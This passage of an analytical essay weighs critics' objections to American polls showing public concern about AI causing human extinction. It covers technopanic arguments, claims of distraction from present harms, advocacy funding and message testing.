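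A history of false alarms is a good reason not to treat public fear as evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten society-changing technologies is dangerous, and that the public fears 90% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the harmless ones. Learning that people fear a particular technology then raises the chance that it is dangerous only from 10% to about 11%. The fear doesn't lower that chance, though, so Reason's argument gives no grounds for thinking AI is safe.

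It also does not rebut the advocates' main argument, which relies on researchers' statements about the danger rather than on the polls. Two of those researchers have responded to the comparison with science fiction. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote that if a superintelligence destroyed humanity, it would probably be because "it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours," not because it turned evil. Geoffrey Hinton said of the risk, "It's not just science fiction."

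Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) cite both remarks as examples of extreme rhetoric in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a longer version of the skeptics' argument. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They recall the panic over electric power, and Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. Russell's prediction was wrong, but it supports their argument less well than the panic over electric power does, because the danger was real and they themselves credit the outcome to successful management of the risk.

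Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also make a prediction, reproducing a "panic cycle" in which fear rises, peaks and then declines as people get used to a technology and see its benefits. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fitted this pattern until late 2024, but then climbed back almost to where it had started. People had become much more familiar with AI in the meantime. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots, a substantial rise since summer 2024, and that more of them expected AI to affect them badly than well. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll likewise found that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse. The cycle may just be slow, but so far greater familiarity with AI has not reduced people's fear.

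### Who were the critics in YouGov's balanced question?

The balanced version of the pause question in YouGov's second poll used a skeptic's phrase, "enormous social and economic benefits," without naming him. The phrase comes from a statement by Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted the statement on 30 March and described ITIF as an "industry-funded" think tank. Fortune (2023) called the center "reliably pro-Big Tech."

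YouGov used only part of Castro's case. He argued in *The Sky Is Not Falling* that the signers had no evidence that language models posed an unprecedented existential risk, and that a pause would let China gain an advantage. He thought the greater risk for most people was that AI would arrive too late to improve their healthcare, help with climate change or prevent accidents at work and on the road.

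With his phrase included, 60% still supported a pause, so skeptics cannot explain the majority by saying respondents had never heard that AI might bring benefits or that anyone opposed the letter. But the result doesn't show that Americans considered the skeptics' case and rejected it. Respondents read one sentence from unnamed "critics," set against more than 1,000 "technology leaders," and it didn't mention China or the possible harms of a delay. Fortune listed China among the main objections to the letter, quoting the investor Daniel Petre, who saw "no way" that the Chinese or the Russians would stop.

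In its published answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute said it believed that the leading labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This is a reasonable answer about OpenAI and its American rivals, but it does not address Castro's point about China. YouGov did not present Castro's objection or the institute's reply to its respondents.

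### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics think AI is already doing serious damage and that warnings of an apocalypse distract from it. Ars Technica reported this view alongside the Reuters/Ipsos poll. It said that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a widely cited critique of large language models, considered worrying about an AI apocalypse misguided. They wanted to concentrate on "transparency, accountability, and preventing exploitative labor practices." Gebru and her co-authors had responded to the pause letter in March 2023, before YouGov ran either poll.

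Emily Bender later called the warnings of extinction a "media stunt" that makes the companies' technology look more powerful than it is. In *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), she argued that policymakers were the ones who were "dangerously distracted." The journalist David Meyer reached a similar view from the Reuters/Ipsos results. In *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023), he was glad that people were listening to experts again but wanted them to worry more about disinformation and bias. He also feared that "a whiff of moral panic" would lead to bad laws, including rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

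Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. People who read texts about existential threats became more afraid of such scenarios but remained much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. This is good evidence against the idea that people can hold only one worry at a time. It is weaker evidence against Bender, because a study of readers cannot show how legislatures divide their limited time or how newspapers divide their limited space.

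FLI denied that it was ignoring present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, which it also called "deeply concerning." Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec with early signers of FLI's letter. A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but many were far more preoccupied with current problems. YouGov's 69% may likewise include many people who would agree with Gebru, Bender and Mitchell about which harms matter.

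### Did campaigners create the concern?

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued since 2023 that fear of extinction is the product of a campaign. Techdirt published her article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* on 14 April 2023, the same day as Orth and Bialik's article. In it she accused AI companies of using fear as marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful, and some activists of making a living from panic. That December, in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she put the funding behind the cause at half a billion dollars. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Neither article mentions an opinion poll.

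She did write about surveys in another series that year, but not YouGov's. According to Ben's Bites' summary of that series, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she criticized the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that tested which messages best persuaded people that AI could cause extinction. They found, for example, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

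An opinion poll is supposed to measure people's views without changing them, unlike a message test, which is designed to find persuasive wording. YouGov also compared wordings, but only to check whether they had swayed respondents.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors made a broader charge in their 2024 paper. They presented polls by Reuters/Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Morning Consult, Monmouth and Pew as signs of how the hype had affected the public. They did not list YouGov, though its polls would have fitted. None of the listed pollsters is an advocacy group, so the complaint shifted from campaigners rigging the questions to campaigners and the press spreading a fear that honest polls then measured.

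The poll they consider most revealing does not support this well. Monmouth asked how worried people were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and the share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But Monmouth published the second figure on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter and a day before the New York Times article about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that the paper describes as a turning point in the coverage. ChatGPT, released the previous November, is a more likely cause of the increase. Weiss-Blatt could reply that the campaign is older than the letter, since she dates its funding to 2014. But it is hard to believe that a young and little-known campaign had already worried 44% of Americans by 2015, and films seem a more likely source of that worry.

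Critics have also questioned the funding of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspected this had influenced how it framed its questions about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned and that there should "definitely" be at least one survey on it. This justifies asking researchers about existential risk, but not any particular wording of the questions.

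Advocates can point to public unease about AI in polls by organizations with no stake in their cause. In 2026 the technology newsletter Newcomer reviewed 13 recent polls on AI, all but two of them from well-known mainstream organizations, and found that job fears and a lack of oversight were driving negative views. The review also supports Reason's position, because losing jobs was by far the biggest fear.

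### Newer objections to polls on slowing AI

Advocates still claim public support, but often for measures milder than a pause. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute describes its polling as independent, though it campaigns for caution about AI.

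In March 2026, ITIF, the parent of Castro's center, attacked a different poll in *Polling as Propaganda*. It accused Blue Rose Research of using a survey to find messages that would help Democrats. Respondents had to choose between helping workers and helping technology companies profit, and later saw a political ad claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF also objected that the report led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful (the same figure as YouGov's, by coincidence) and buried a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists, 44% to 41%.

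Little of this criticism applies to YouGov's April polls. YouGov did mention "profound risks" before asking about a pause, which resembles the loaded language ITIF complained about. But it offered no false choice and had no party to help. ITIF also conceded that people's underlying anxieties about AI were real.

The charge of manufacturing concern has taken a new form, partly because of advocates' own findings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more engaged in governing AI, concluded that communication centered on existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization." They wrote that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth or see how extinction relates to their own lives. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

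Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and an early critic of the pause letter, cited a similar study by a British group in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He wrote that the extinction message had largely failed and that the "anti-AI coalition" was now surveying people to find what else would turn them against AI. He said he respected anyone who sincerely feared extinction, but not organizations that chose their concerns by how well they persuaded people. He compared the result to the fear of nuclear power, which he said oil companies had encouraged and which he said had led to millions of deaths from air pollution.

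Campaigners do test messages and train people to spread them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where video creators who usually covered subjects like romance novels got advice on how to warn their audiences about rogue AI. That summer, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported focus groups' reactions to messages about AI risk. The most effective case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, and only later came to catastrophe.

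Advocates could defend this as ordinary persuasion, since a group can lead with the harm its audience cares about most and still believe in the others. The practice also partly satisfies the critics who wanted more attention to present harms. Ng's objection holds only if a group plays up a danger it does not believe in, and no one can tell from a message test what its sponsors believe.

The newer charge is also hard to reconcile with the older one. In 2024 Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors warned that doomsday rhetoric was having a real influence on public opinion. By 2026, according to the directory Reletter, her newsletter had run the headline that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings." The part about mobilization is plausible, since few voters rank AI among their top issues, but 45% of respondents in YouGov's poll that spring said they were concerned about AI ending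 the human race.
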